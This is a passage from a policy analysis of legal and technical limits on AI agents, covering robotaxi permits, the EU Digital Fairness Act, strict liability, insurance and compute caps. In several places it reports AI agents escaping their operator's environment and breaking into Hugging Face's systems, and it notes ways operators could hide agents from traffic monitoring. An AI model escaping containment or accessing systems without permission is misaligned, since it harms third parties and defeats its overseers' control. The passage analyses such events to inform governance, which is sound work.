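California lets a company remove the human driver only under a permit that the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can change or withdraw. A company needs separate permits to test cars with a safety driver, to test them without one and to offer them to the public. The permit for public use covers only stated operating conditions, such as the types of road on which the car may drive itself. Driver-assistance systems need no such permit, because a person is supposed to supervise them.

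Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026), the company voluntarily paused freeway rides in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to freeways in July. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles holding back traffic in San Francisco.

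On November 11, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, for both testing and paid rides. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety", although Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the construction zone incident. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* adds that the incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective measures. The ban will remain until Waymo shows the DMV that it has fixed the problem. Waymo's cars still run on ordinary streets, and the company can test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel.

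Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo complied and also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, which the order did not require. Waymo had much to lose by resisting, because the same regulator controls its permission to drive anywhere in California. The industry had also seen what happened to Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors. In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another car had knocked her into its path. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, partly because it believed the company had withheld information about the accident. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide, and General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business in December 2024.

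Permit limits on driverless cars have loosened over the years, as they were designed to. A company gains access to more roads as it builds up a record, and can lose access to some of them within days. Waymo expanded its service area in California as recently as August 2026. This is quite different from keeping AI non-agentic, because the permits are meant to let autonomous cars onto the road eventually.

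Enforcement works well here because a breach is easy to see. Anyone can recognise an empty Waymo on a freeway, and a video of one trying to pass the police circulated widely. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* dates the first incident to just six days before the ban. A single operator can also change the software in every car. Copies of the OpenClaw agent, by contrast, belong to many thousands of users, who often run them on their own computers.

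A permit for a general-purpose agent would also need to list the tasks it covers, much as a robotaxi permit lists roads. A regulator could allow an agent to manage a calendar and draft letters but not to make payments or sign contracts, and widen the list as evidence accumulated. But driving is a single activity with familiar standards of failure, and regulators can compare a robotaxi's crash rate with that of human drivers. Reed and colleagues caution that rules of this kind are specific to their activity, so it is hard to generalise from them. Nobody has an equivalent of the crash rate for an agent that both negotiates leases and edits databases. Permits would therefore suit agents built for one regulated job, such as prescribing drugs or managing investments, better than a personal assistant that handles many kinds of task.

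### Shopping agents and the Digital Fairness Act

On November 11, the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act. Article 26 would apply to companies that offer consumers AI agents able to make contracts for them. According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), the software would have to let consumers choose on first use whether to confirm every contract, only some (for example, those above a certain price), or none, and let them change the setting at any time.

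This makes human approval the consumer's choice. Consumers could choose an agent that never asks, and many probably would. Most of Claude Code's users had switched off at least some permission requests. Programmers may be more comfortable with this than people spending their own money, but a shopper who has approved fifty correct grocery orders has little reason to read the next one. The proposal leaves the decision to the person whose money is at stake, without claiming that full autonomy is safe. That is reasonable when the risk is a bad purchase, but not when the harm falls on somebody else.

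Confirmation would be compulsory only if the agent's provider was paid for proposing a contract or had another conflict of interest. The agent would then have to disclose the conflict and ask the consumer, whatever setting they had chosen. An agent funded by a monthly subscription could reorder washing powder without asking, but one that earned a commission on the powder would have to ask. William Fry thinks the rule may also catch a retailer's own assistant, which could then never buy from the retailer's catalogue without approval.

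Article 26 would let a provider's agent act alone if the provider gave up commissions. Like the FDA's exemption, which rewards developers for leaving the decision to a doctor, this would give companies a commercial reason to change their behaviour, but it would favour action over advice. It could make agents more trustworthy and therefore more widely used.

EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover in the cross-border cases it handles itself. For a company earning $40 billion a year, roughly OpenAI's current rate, the maximum fine would be $2.4 billion. Inspectors could check compliance fairly easily by opening an account and looking for the choice, although a hidden commission would be harder to find. The proposal has no enforcement record yet because Parliament and the member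 states still have to agree on a text. The current draft would apply 12 months after it enters into force.

Unlike the other three laws, Article 26 is written for general agents, so the comparison needs little adjustment. But its coverage is narrow. It excludes financial services and applies to traders who supply agents to consumers, so it would not affect a company's internal agents or a program somebody writes for themselves. The Commission also seems to assume that agents will become a normal way to shop. Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) lists the agent rules alongside reminders for free trials, as one consumer protection among many.

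### Why some limits held

The freeway ban took effect fastest and left Waymo the least room to evade it, mainly because Waymo needs a licence. Visibility alone would not have been enough, since anyone could see the cars enter construction zones in the spring, yet Waymo's voluntary pause ended after about two months without solving the problem. The licence let the DMV impose a penalty immediately, without proving harm in court. In terms of the repeated game, it both shortened the detection lag and increased the penalty for a breach.

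The medical exemption has lasted ten years for a different reason. Developers who qualify earn more by staying within it, so most of the pressure has been to widen the definition of advice. The FDA resisted that pressure in 2022, but a regulator must keep resisting it as products change. If a similar exemption spared general AI advisers from strict rules on agents, companies would presumably argue each year that a little more action still counted as advice.

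Under Article 22, a lender needs no licence to use a scoring program, an applicant can't tell when the rule is broken, and a company saves nothing by adding a real human reviewer. The rule has survived in the EU partly because civil society groups defended it and partly because its exceptions make it tolerable for most businesses. Britain's change shows how easily a government can loosen such a rule when it wants companies to automate more. A ban on agents written like Article 22 would probably weaken in the same way, with companies first appointing reviewers in name only and governments later permitting agents in general.

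A licensing requirement for general-purpose AI would be easiest to enforce against the few companies that sell agents to millions of people. Regulators could find them, test their products and suspend their licences, as California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits in 2023. The requirement might also be enforceable against companies that host open-weight models for rent. Enforcement would weaken as agents move onto private computers or inside companies, where outsiders are less likely to see what they do.

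The timing of a restriction may matter as much as its design. California required permits before robotaxis carried paying passengers, and Congress wrote the medical exemption before hospitals could buy language models. France restricted automated decisions decades before anyone sold AI agents. Each limit was in place before enough people bought or sold the product to organise against it, whereas a restriction on agents would take away something people already use. The closest precedent among these cases is the freeway bar, which withdrew a service from paying customers. It covered only one kind of road, followed a specific, visible danger, and included conditions under which Waymo could resume the service.

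## Liability and insurance

Liability law makes a company pay for the harm its products cause, without requiring a regulator to approve them in advance. It can also apply to agents that a developer never sells. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running internally escaped their closed environment, reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models breached other companies' systems, according to The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*. No shop's block or provider's terms of use would have applied to these agents, but the owner of a damaged system can sue whoever ran them. If such lawsuits were costly enough, a company might decide to offer only AI that gives advice.

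### Aguirre's scheme

Someone harmed by software in the United States usually has to prove that somebody was careless. Aguirre considers this too weak for the most dangerous AI. Fault is hard to trace in a system that nobody fully understands, and lawsuits tend to end years later in payments that large companies hardly notice. He wants legislators to declare that creating and operating AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable is "abnormally dangerous", a legal category that already covers activities such as transporting explosives. That would have three effects:

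- **Strict liability.** The company pays for any harm, even if it took every reasonable precaution.
- **Joint and several liability.** A victim can collect the whole sum from any responsible company, such as the model's developer or the business that built the scaffold. Those companies then divide the bill among themselves.
- **Personal liability.** Executives and board members answer personally for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

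Judges could also order a company to stop an activity that endangers the public.

A safe harbour returns a developer to ordinary fault-based liability. Aguirre proposes one for each of five kinds of system: those that use little computing power, "weak" systems (below expert level at their intended tasks), "narrow" systems (built for a fixed, limited set of tasks), "passive" systems, and systems with a guarantee of safety and control. For the first kind, the developer only has to supply credible estimates of computing power. For the others, the developer writes a safety case, which an agency or an accredited auditor accepts or rejects.

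The scheme's main advantage is speed. Developers are already liable for some of the harm they cause, so a legislature could raise the standard without first creating a regulator. Aguirre does not think liability alone can prevent large-scale disasters. He expects regulation to take over later, with the safe harbours becoming its lighter tiers.

### Whether a general predictor could count as passive

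The passive safe harbour matters most for non-agentic use, because Aguirre means it for highly capable, general systems that can barely act or finish long, complicated jobs unless a person is directly involved and in charge. To qualify, a system must stay this limited "even under modest modification".

Read literally, this test would exclude every capable general predictor, because adding a short scaffold, like the one in the invoice example, is surely a modest modification. Aguirre lists GPT-4 as a system without strong autonomy, but he also lists it as lacking strong intelligence, so it could probably have used the safe harbour for weak systems even if it failed this test. A model that matches human experts at its tasks could not use that safe harbour.

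A court could instead decide that "modification" means changing the model's parameters. Almost any predictor would then qualify for the lighter liability, even if customers routinely turned it into agents and its developer profited from them.

Under a more useful reading, the safe harbour would depend on what outsiders can do with the system as the developer supplies it. A developer that keeps its model on its own computers, withholds tool calling and closes accounts that run scaffolds could argue that turning the model into an agent takes real effort. An auditor could check this by giving a hired team two weeks and $10,000 to try, and refuse the safe harbour if the agent finished long jobs reliably. An open-weight model would almost certainly fail, because Aguirre wants assessors to assume that people will remove any safeguard they can from a widely available model. Scientist AI might also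 fail if its developers published it, because their guarantee does not cover scaffolds.

If no general predictor qualifies, a developer gets no special legal reward for giving up agents. It would still pay less if its predictor did less harm, but it would be strictly liable for its share of the harm caused by customers' scaffolds. That liability would push it to police its customers or stop offering capable general models, which is more than Aguirre wants.

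### When liability deters

Let G be the extra profit a company would make each year by selling agents, and Δp the extra probability each year that those agents cause a disaster. Let H be the cost of the disaster and W the most the company can pay. Under strict liability, a company that cares only about its expected profit stays non-agentic if

G < Δp × min(H, W)

The smaller of H and W appears in the condition because a bankrupt company pays no more than it has. Suppose agents would bring in an extra $2 billion a year and add a 1% yearly risk of a $500 billion disaster:

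| What the company can pay | Expected yearly cost | Does a $2 billion gain outweigh it? |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion or more | $5 billion | No |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | Yes |
| $1 billion | $10 million | Yes |

In this example, liability deters only a company that can pay more than $200 billion. A company worth $1 billion is unlikely to earn an extra $2 billion a year from agents, but any gain above $10 million makes selling them worthwhile. Strict liability could therefore drive the richest developers out of the market for agents and leave it to those with the fewest assets. In the repeated game, strict liability would greatly reduce a rich developer's gain from defecting but hardly change a start-up's.

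A rich company could also limit its liability by selling agents through a subsidiary with few assets, since a parent company doesn't normally owe its subsidiary's debts. Even without a subsidiary, the company's ability to pay would shrink after a disaster, because its share price would probably collapse.

Joint and several liability solves part of this problem. If the start-up's agent runs on a model from a developer worth $300 billion, victims can collect from the developer as well. The developer then faces an expected cost of $3 billion a year from that one customer's agents and has a strong reason to refuse the business. Joint liability would thus give providers a financial motive for the access rules they now set mainly for other reasons. It would not help if the start-up had downloaded its model from a developer that the court could not reach.

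Personal liability works differently, since the head of a small company would fear prison as much as the head of a large one. But Aguirre would reserve it for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, so an executive who sold agents after careful testing would risk only the company's money.

In 2024, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a way to charge companies for the risk of disasters they could never pay for. When AI caused a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages reflecting the larger risk. Suppose the agents in the example have a 50% chance each year of causing such an accident. If damages were $10 billion, the company worth $100 billion could pay them, and its expected cost would be the full $5 billion a year. The start-up still could not pay them, but its expected cost would rise from $10 million a year to as much as $500 million.

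One difficulty with this idea is that courts can award punitive damages only if someone sues. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the company's chief executive said he did not plan to sue, and Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* notes that neither the break-in nor the similar incidents caused any reported damage. The US Supreme Court has also held that punitive damages of ten or more times the actual loss will rarely be constitutional, so a legislature might have to collect the money as a fine instead.

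### Compulsory insurance

A law could require anyone who sells or runs agents to carry insurance for the full harm the agents might cause. In the example, an insurer would have to charge at least $5 billion a year for $500 billion of cover, whether its customer was a start-up or a large company. The start-up could not afford the premium and so could not sell agents.

Insurance would also make developers pay for the risk sooner. A developer worried about surviving the next two years may ignore a lawsuit that might come in ten, but it would have to pay this month's premium. That premium would be based on the insurer's estimate of the risk instead of the developer's. In the example, a developer that puts the risk below 0.4% a year will sell agents even if it can pay for the whole disaster, and the developers most eager to sell are likely to be those with the lowest estimates. An insurer that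 underestimated the risk would lose its own money.

But no insurer could write such a policy. *The coverage gap*, from aicentral, cites Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from a single company, at most a thousandth of the harm in the example. If the law required only $500 million of cover, the premium would start at about $5 million, and the start-up's expected cost would rise from $10 million a year to $15 million. According to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026), Deloitte expects AI insurance premiums worldwide to reach at most $4.8 billion by 2032, less than the single premium needed in the example.

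Besides the size of a single loss, insurers face the risk that many losses will occur together. They depend on losses being largely independent, so that many customers' premiums pay for a few customers' claims. But thousands of businesses run agents on the same few models, so a fault in one model could produce thousands of claims at once.

Nuclear power posed a similar problem in the 1950s. Artzt and deVadoss, in *Agentic AI and the law*, recall that no insurer would offer unlimited cover for a nuclear accident, which led Congress to pass the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Under the present version, the owner of a large reactor must buy about $500 million of private insurance. If the damages from an accident exceed that, all the reactor owners pay into a shared fund. The two layers total roughly $16 billion, and the law caps the industry's liability at that amount. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel*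 that experts discussed a version for AI at a congressional panel in October.

Copying the cap would defeat the purpose of a restriction. Congress wanted companies to build reactors, and the cap made that affordable by leaving the public with the risk of losses above it. In the example, a $16 billion cap would reduce the expected cost of selling agents to $160 million a year, or 8% of the extra profit. The shared fund is more promising to copy. If every developer had to help pay for a rival's disaster, each would have a reason to watch the others and report recklessness.

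A government could also provide the cover that private insurers can't and charge for it. If private insurers covered the first $500 million of liability, the government would charge about $5 billion a year to cover the rest. The charge would in effect be a tax on selling AI agents, and officials would have to defend their estimate of the risk against companies that called it far too high.

### European law

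Neither Europe nor the United States has adopted anything like Aguirre's scheme. If a victim must prove carelessness, the company's expected cost is only q × Δp × min(H, W), where q is the chance that the victim succeeds. If q is 30%, even a company that could pay the full $500 billion faces an expected cost of only $1.5 billion, so it still sells agents. q would have to be above 40% to deter the company.

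The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made it more likely that AI providers would be held liable for harm. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, courts could have requested evidence from providers and, under certain conditions, presumed that the provider's fault had caused the harm. A committee of the European Parliament, in *AI liability directive*, called the proposal premature and unnecessary. The Commission listed it for withdrawal in February 2025 after concluding that governments were unlikely to agree. The official notice followed on October 6, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

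The EU did pass a stricter law on defective products, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). It covers products that go on sale after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. In June, only Hungary had done so, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. On December 4, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) confirmed the deadline, and Ireland had still not published a draft.

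The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. A victim has to show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, but not that anyone was careless. If technical complexity makes a defect or its effects too hard for the victim to prove, the court can presume them once the victim shows they are likely. A manufacturer can't limit its liability by contract, and national law can't cap it. Under one recital, which seems written with agents in mind, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes.

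However, the directive doesn't cover most of what could go wrong with an ordinary agent. It compensates people, not companies, so Hugging Face could not have used it. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, such as a family's photographs, but not purely financial losses, such as savings that an agent spends on the wrong flights. A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed that defence. An AI developer might well succeed with this argument, since researchers can't yet predict much of what an agent will do.

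The directive might favour advice over action in one respect, because it excludes information itself. A developer whose chatbot gave harmful advice could argue that the answer was only information, even though the chatbot is software, but this argument would hardly be available to a developer whose agent carried out the same advice. Courts will have to decide whether the chatbot developer's argument succeeds.

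The directive exempts free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Volunteers who publish a scaffold would not be liable, but a company that built the scaffold into a product for sale would be. The same applies to open-weight models, though there is some doubt about what counts as commercial, since a company may give its model away to attract paying customers. Some licences are also too restrictive to count as open source. Where the exemption applies, the victim can sue only the company that assembled the agent, which may be a start-up with $1 million in the bank. The directive does not require manufacturers to buy insurance, and if the company goes bankrupt, member states are allowed but not required to compensate its victims.

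In Britain, the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, proposed on October 8, 2026 that software and AI be treated as products under strict liability. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026), the commission's final report is expected in late 2027, and the government would then decide whether to legislate.

### American negligence law

In the United States, someone harmed by an AI agent would most likely sue for negligence. Keith explains that the victim must show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and thereby caused an injury that the law recognises. Much depends on whether the company could have foreseen the harm, which is harder to deny after each new incident. The disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta therefore probably strengthened future victims' cases.

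Negligence law is poorly suited to keeping AI non-agentic. In 1980, the economist Steven Shavell showed that negligence mainly affects how carefully people do something, while strict liability also affects how much of it they do. A company that takes reasonable care in testing and monitoring its agents pays nothing for the harm they still cause, so negligence law gives it no reason to sell fewer of them. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't remove the risk that agents pose to other people. A court could in theory find it careless to sell an agent when an AI that only gives advice would have been enough, but judges would probably hesitate to say that about a product that millions of people use.

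Victims may also struggle to show whose agent harmed them. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who lets an agent speed up a home internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and consults several companies' models, including cheap open-weight ones. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Every provider denies responsibility, and some of the agents no longer exist.

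One proposal is the "A-corp", a registered company that people own and AI agents run, in which every valid action carries a digital certificate that can be traced to the owners. This would make agents easier to trace, but it would also let them hold property and sign contracts through a legal entity, which is the opposite of non-agentic use. Unless the law set a minimum for its funds, an A-corp could also have too little money for liability to deter it.

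When several people are involved in a harm, each can blame the others. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, considers a user who gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. If the agent cheated customers, its developer could blame the user's reckless instruction, and the user could reply that no reasonable person expects a shopping assistant to commit fraud.

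*California AB 316* (2025) bars defendants that developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Without this rule, giving software more freedom might have reduced a company's liability, which would have rewarded it for replacing advisers with agents. But the law creates no new duty to pay. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it or that someone else was at fault. The argument that the harm was unforeseeable may be most convincing for the most autonomous agents, because their choices are the hardest to predict.

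Victims of a break-in could also sue under the federal anti-hacking law, but that law requires intent. The Indian Express reports that no court has decided how to establish it when software acts by itself. In the Perplexity case, the Ninth Circuit treated the agent as the user's tool. That reasoning is hard to apply to OpenAI's escaped agents, because nobody had told them to enter Hugging Face's systems.

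### What insurers cover and exclude

Most businesses that use agents will never face a $500 billion claim, but an agent may lose a customer's data or order far too much stock. Until recently, ordinary business insurance often covered such accidents because the policies did not mention AI. Insurers are now ending this "silent" cover.

In January 2026, ISO, which drafts standard American insurance policies, released three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest stops a business's general liability policy from covering injury, property damage and harms such as defamation arising from generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) quotes a lawyer who sees more and more insurers asking state regulators for permission to use these exclusions and expects insurers to start using them soon. Artzt and deVadoss write that most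 large insurers have already adopted this wording or something broader. The insurer W.R. Berkley has proposed excluding claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, while AIG told regulators that it had no immediate plans to use its own exclusion, according to aicentral.

These exclusions give businesses little insurance reason to restrict AI to non-agentic use, because they depend on whether a business uses AI, not on what the AI is allowed to do. A shop would have no cover if its chatbot gave a customer dangerous advice, just as it would have none if its agent shipped the wrong chemical. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* lists AI-generated recommendations and chatbot statements among the outputs that could lead to an uninsured claim.

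Cyber insurance still covers more. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) explains that a typical policy covers unauthorised access by a person or a program, so a company in Hugging Face's position could probably claim. The company that ran the agent is in a weaker position, because its own cyber policy may not pay for an attack on somebody else and its professional liability policy usually requires a wrongful act by the company. Reuters describes another gap, in which an agent with permission to repair a network might expose private data without any break-in. Insurers have begun to clarify their wording. Beazley, for example, added a clause on AI-related attacks to its cyber policy in September, according to Insurance Age's *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement* (2026).

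A few insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re insures both developers and users against a model's mistakes. Armilla tests a model before insuring it and declines anything related to medical diagnosis or mental health. According to Newsmax, one property company tried to insure its AI agent as an ordinary employee and had to buy a special policy instead. Erin Kenneally, interviewed in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), says that most companies have bought no such cover and that insurers are excluding AI faster than they are adding cover for it. Her company has an interest in this gap because it aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risks.

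Premiums that rise with an AI system's autonomy would support a restriction better than exclusions do, and insurers have taken a first step towards them. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* reports that insurers are beginning to distinguish AI under meaningful human oversight from systems that run with little or none. It advises insurers to ask whether a named person is accountable for each autonomous system and what the system can access. Businesses with poor answers may face higher premiums or lose cover. Insurers are still mostly asking questions rather than setting premiums by level of autonomy, because they have few past claims from which to calculate a price.

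Accurately priced insurance would discourage companies from using some agents, but not most. Suppose an agent that handles a company's invoices saves $200,000 a year in wages and adds a 2% yearly risk of a $1 million loss. A fair extra premium would be about $20,000, which the company would gladly pay. If the agent could also move money between the company's accounts, with a 2% risk of losing $20 million, the extra premium would be $400,000, and the company would do better to have an employee approve the transfers. Insurance would therefore lead companies to put people back in charge of the riskiest actions and let agents take over the rest.

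Insurers would also have a reason to check whether those reviewers read what they approve, because insurers would pay for the resulting harm if they didn't. A regulator may be satisfied that a company has appointed a reviewer. An insurer could insert fake dangerous requests, as Anthropic did in its study, and charge more if the reviewer approved most of them.

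## Conditions tied to computing power

Every agent needs chips to run its model, and few companies make the most powerful chips or rent them out. A government could therefore attach conditions to the hardware and reach people who would never apply for a licence or agree to a developer's terms. Insurers and courts may not reach these people, because an insurer can charge more for an agent only if somebody asks for cover, and a court can act only against a defendant it can find.

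### Why hardware is a control point

In *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre contrasts chips with software, which costs almost nothing to copy and crosses borders easily. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the vast majority of these chips, and a few companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Google design them. Aguirre argues that once a legal limit existed, checking compliance would require only a handful of large companies to cooperate.

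Computing is also easy to count. A regulator can calculate the most computing a company could have used to train a model, but nobody can calculate a similar upper limit for how autonomous the resulting model is. For example, if a company ran 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, and each performs about 10^15 operations a second, it used at most about 8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Chips can also help enforce a rule. Each AI chip holds a secret cryptographic key that it can use to sign messages. Phones use the same kind of feature to block unapproved software or to lock after a theft. Aguirre says that the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version of such controls, and that companies like IBM and Intel sell processors with extra capacity that the companies can unlock later.

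### Conditions on the chips

Rules could require AI chips to have their location verified. A test server sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a signed reply. Light travels about 3,000 km in 10 milliseconds, so if the round trip takes no longer than that, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer. Using several servers can narrow down the location. In 2025, US Senator Tom Cotton proposed requiring location checks on exported AI chips, mainly to keep them out of China.

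A chip could also block connections to any chip that isn't on an approved list. Training a large model requires very fast links between thousands of chips, so a short list would prevent the largest training runs. This limit would hardly affect agents, because many small, separate clusters can each run copies of a finished model.

A renewable licence would let a chip perform only a set amount of computing before it needed new permission. A cluster running at 10^20 FLOP per second uses about 6 × 10^25 FLOP a week. If a regulator licensed that amount each Monday and then learned that the owner was running forbidden agents, it could withhold the next licence, and the cluster would stop within seven days. In the repeated game, the licence would make the penalty for a breach larger and faster, much as California's permit did for Waymo. But the regulator would still have to learn of the breach some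 other way.

Attested training is probably the most useful condition for a non-agentic rule. In attested training, the chips produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and amount of computing used to train a model. A developer could use this proof to show that it had left out agentic training, and LawZero could use it to show that Scientist AI was trained on a fixed dataset, as the design requires.

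However, the proof does not cover what other people do to the model later, and they can train it to be a better agent with so little computation that no regulator could watch every such job. Jiayi Pan and colleagues nearly tripled an open-weight model's score as a programming agent by training it on only 491 records of agents at work. Their model had 32 billion parameters, and training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. If the records averaged 20,000 tokens, one pass through them took about 2 × 10^18 FLOP, or roughly half an hour on a single H100 at full speed.

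### Checks by cloud companies

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which could check customers before serving them. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft British law by the campaign group ControlAI, is broader. The government would designate major suppliers of computing power, and each would keep a register of its customers, how much they use and their purpose, "so far as is known to the provider". Any supplier that suspected a customer of breaking the law would have to report it.

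A register like this would help inspectors decide whom to visit, but it would not identify agents. A customer could truthfully give its purpose as "customer service" whether or not employees approved the software's actions.

Cloud companies could also forbid agents in their contracts. A company that hosts an open-weight model and charges by the token receives its customers' text, just as OpenAI and Anthropic do, so it could recognise an agent's log if the log wasn't disguised. Few people can run the largest open-weight models at home, so a legal duty on hosting companies would bring much of the use of these models under the same kind of rules as closed models. A company that rents out bare chips knows much less. It can measure how hard the chips are working, how much power they draw and how much data enters and leaves, but customers usually encrypt the data.

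### What Aguirre's caps would allow

Aguirre proposes two hard but adjustable limits. One would cap the total computation behind any model's output at 10^27 FLOP, which in practice mostly limits training. The other would cap the speed of any system at 10^20 FLOP per second. Companies would have to report any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second. A cluster running at the maximum speed would reach the 10^27 FLOP cap in about four months.

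The running cap would leave room for many agents. A language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it produces, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. At the cap of 10^20 FLOP per second, it could produce 5 × 10^8 tokens per second. If each agent needs 50 tokens per second, ten million could work at once.

| Hardware | FLOP per second | Agents at 50 tokens a second each |
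|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 10^15 | 100 |
| 1,000 H100s (reporting threshold) | 10^18 | 100,000 |
| 100,000 H100s (cap) | 10^20 | 10,000,000 |

These figures ignore efficiency losses, which are large because chips producing text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Even at a tenth of full speed, a system at the cap could run a million agents. Meta's Muse had just over ten million accounts in October, and most of those users' agents were probably idle at any given moment. A company with more customers could presumably run a second system, as long as the two did not work together as one.

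The cap does limit the most powerful systems. If a model needed a thousand times as many operations per token, a system at the cap could run only 10,000 copies at that speed. This suits Aguirre's aim of keeping AI from becoming too powerful or operating too quickly, but the cap does not separate agents from predictors. The model in the invoice program uses the same computing power per token whether a person or a scaffold acts on its answer. To rule out even one such agent, the cap would have to be below 10^13 FLOP per second, a hundredth of the speed of a single H100, and that would also rule out a chatbot running at the same speed.

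The training cap has the same weakness. When Aguirre published it in March 2025, the limit of 10^27 FLOP was more than anyone had used to train a model. It would therefore have allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a capable programming agent released the month before.

A limit on a whole country's hardware might do more, but the resulting shortage might reduce the use of AI for advice more than agentic use. In March 2026, Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in the U.S. Senate that would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI's dangers. Scarcer computing would cost more, which would price out hobbyists who leave an agent running all day. But a business whose agent replaces a $200,000 salary could easily outbid somebody who wants advice on a letter.

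### Whether hardware can tell an agent from a predictor

Researchers can infer a lot about a computing job from how it uses hardware. In 2022, a group at MIT published processor and memory records from jobs on its supercomputer, labelled by type of neural network, so others could train classifiers on them. Training also looks different from running a model because it keeps many chips exchanging data for weeks. Lennart Heim and colleagues suggested in 2024 that cloud companies could use such signals to verify what their largest customers were doing.

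A chip performs the same multiplications whether or not anybody acts on the model's output, so its computations don't show which is happening. Network traffic gives better clues, because an agent using tools exchanges messages in a recognisable rhythm. AgentPrint, a research tool from 2025, identified particular agents from their encrypted traffic with users, scoring 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the operators of those agents weren't trying to hide them. An operator who was could add random delays or pad the messages, and a classifier trained on known agents may do worse on home-made ones.

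Long-running sessions are another possible signal of agentic use, since a person is unlikely to type questions for 12 hours without a break. But a hospital summarising patient records overnight would produce an equally long session without using an agent. A scaffold can also avoid long sessions by opening a new one for each call.

A more direct approach would be to forbid servers with AI chips from opening outbound connections. They could still answer requests, but an agent whose scaffold ran on them could no longer search the web, send an email or place an order.

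The writer's invoice program would work as before, because it runs on the writer's own computer and the server only answers its requests. A company could do the same for millions of customers by running its scaffolds on ordinary servers, which need no AI chips. Banning outbound connections from those servers as well would break a large part of the internet.

The condition would still help contain agents. A block that no software on the server could switch off would have made it harder for OpenAI's agents to reach Hugging Face in July. But it would not keep a developer from using agents for research, because the agents can write code and train models without leaving the data centre.

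In principle, a stricter condition could also cover the user's computer. Servers would respond only to approved devices that show the text to a person and keep other software from reading it. A user could not then paste a drafted letter into an email, and a programmer would have to retype every line of suggested code. Anyone determined to build an agent could still point a camera at the screen, so the restriction would only slow them down, while making advice much less useful to honest customers.

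### How progress erodes a cap

A fixed cap on computing power becomes looser every year because developers find ways to get the same performance from less computing. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If it keeps halving every eight months, performance that needs 10^27 FLOP today would need only 10^25 FLOP, Aguirre's reporting threshold, in about four and a half years. This would take a little under three years if the computing needed halved every 5 months, and nearly eight years if it halved every 14.

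Aguirre acknowledges that a cap would not stay useful for very long if the most capable systems followed the trend in image recognition, where the computing needed fell at a similar rate, by a factor of 2.5 each year. Progress may be less steady than that. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that most of the measured progress in language models came from one design change, the move to the transformer, and that its benefit grows with scale. Future gains might come in occasional jumps, which would be harder for a regulator to plan for.

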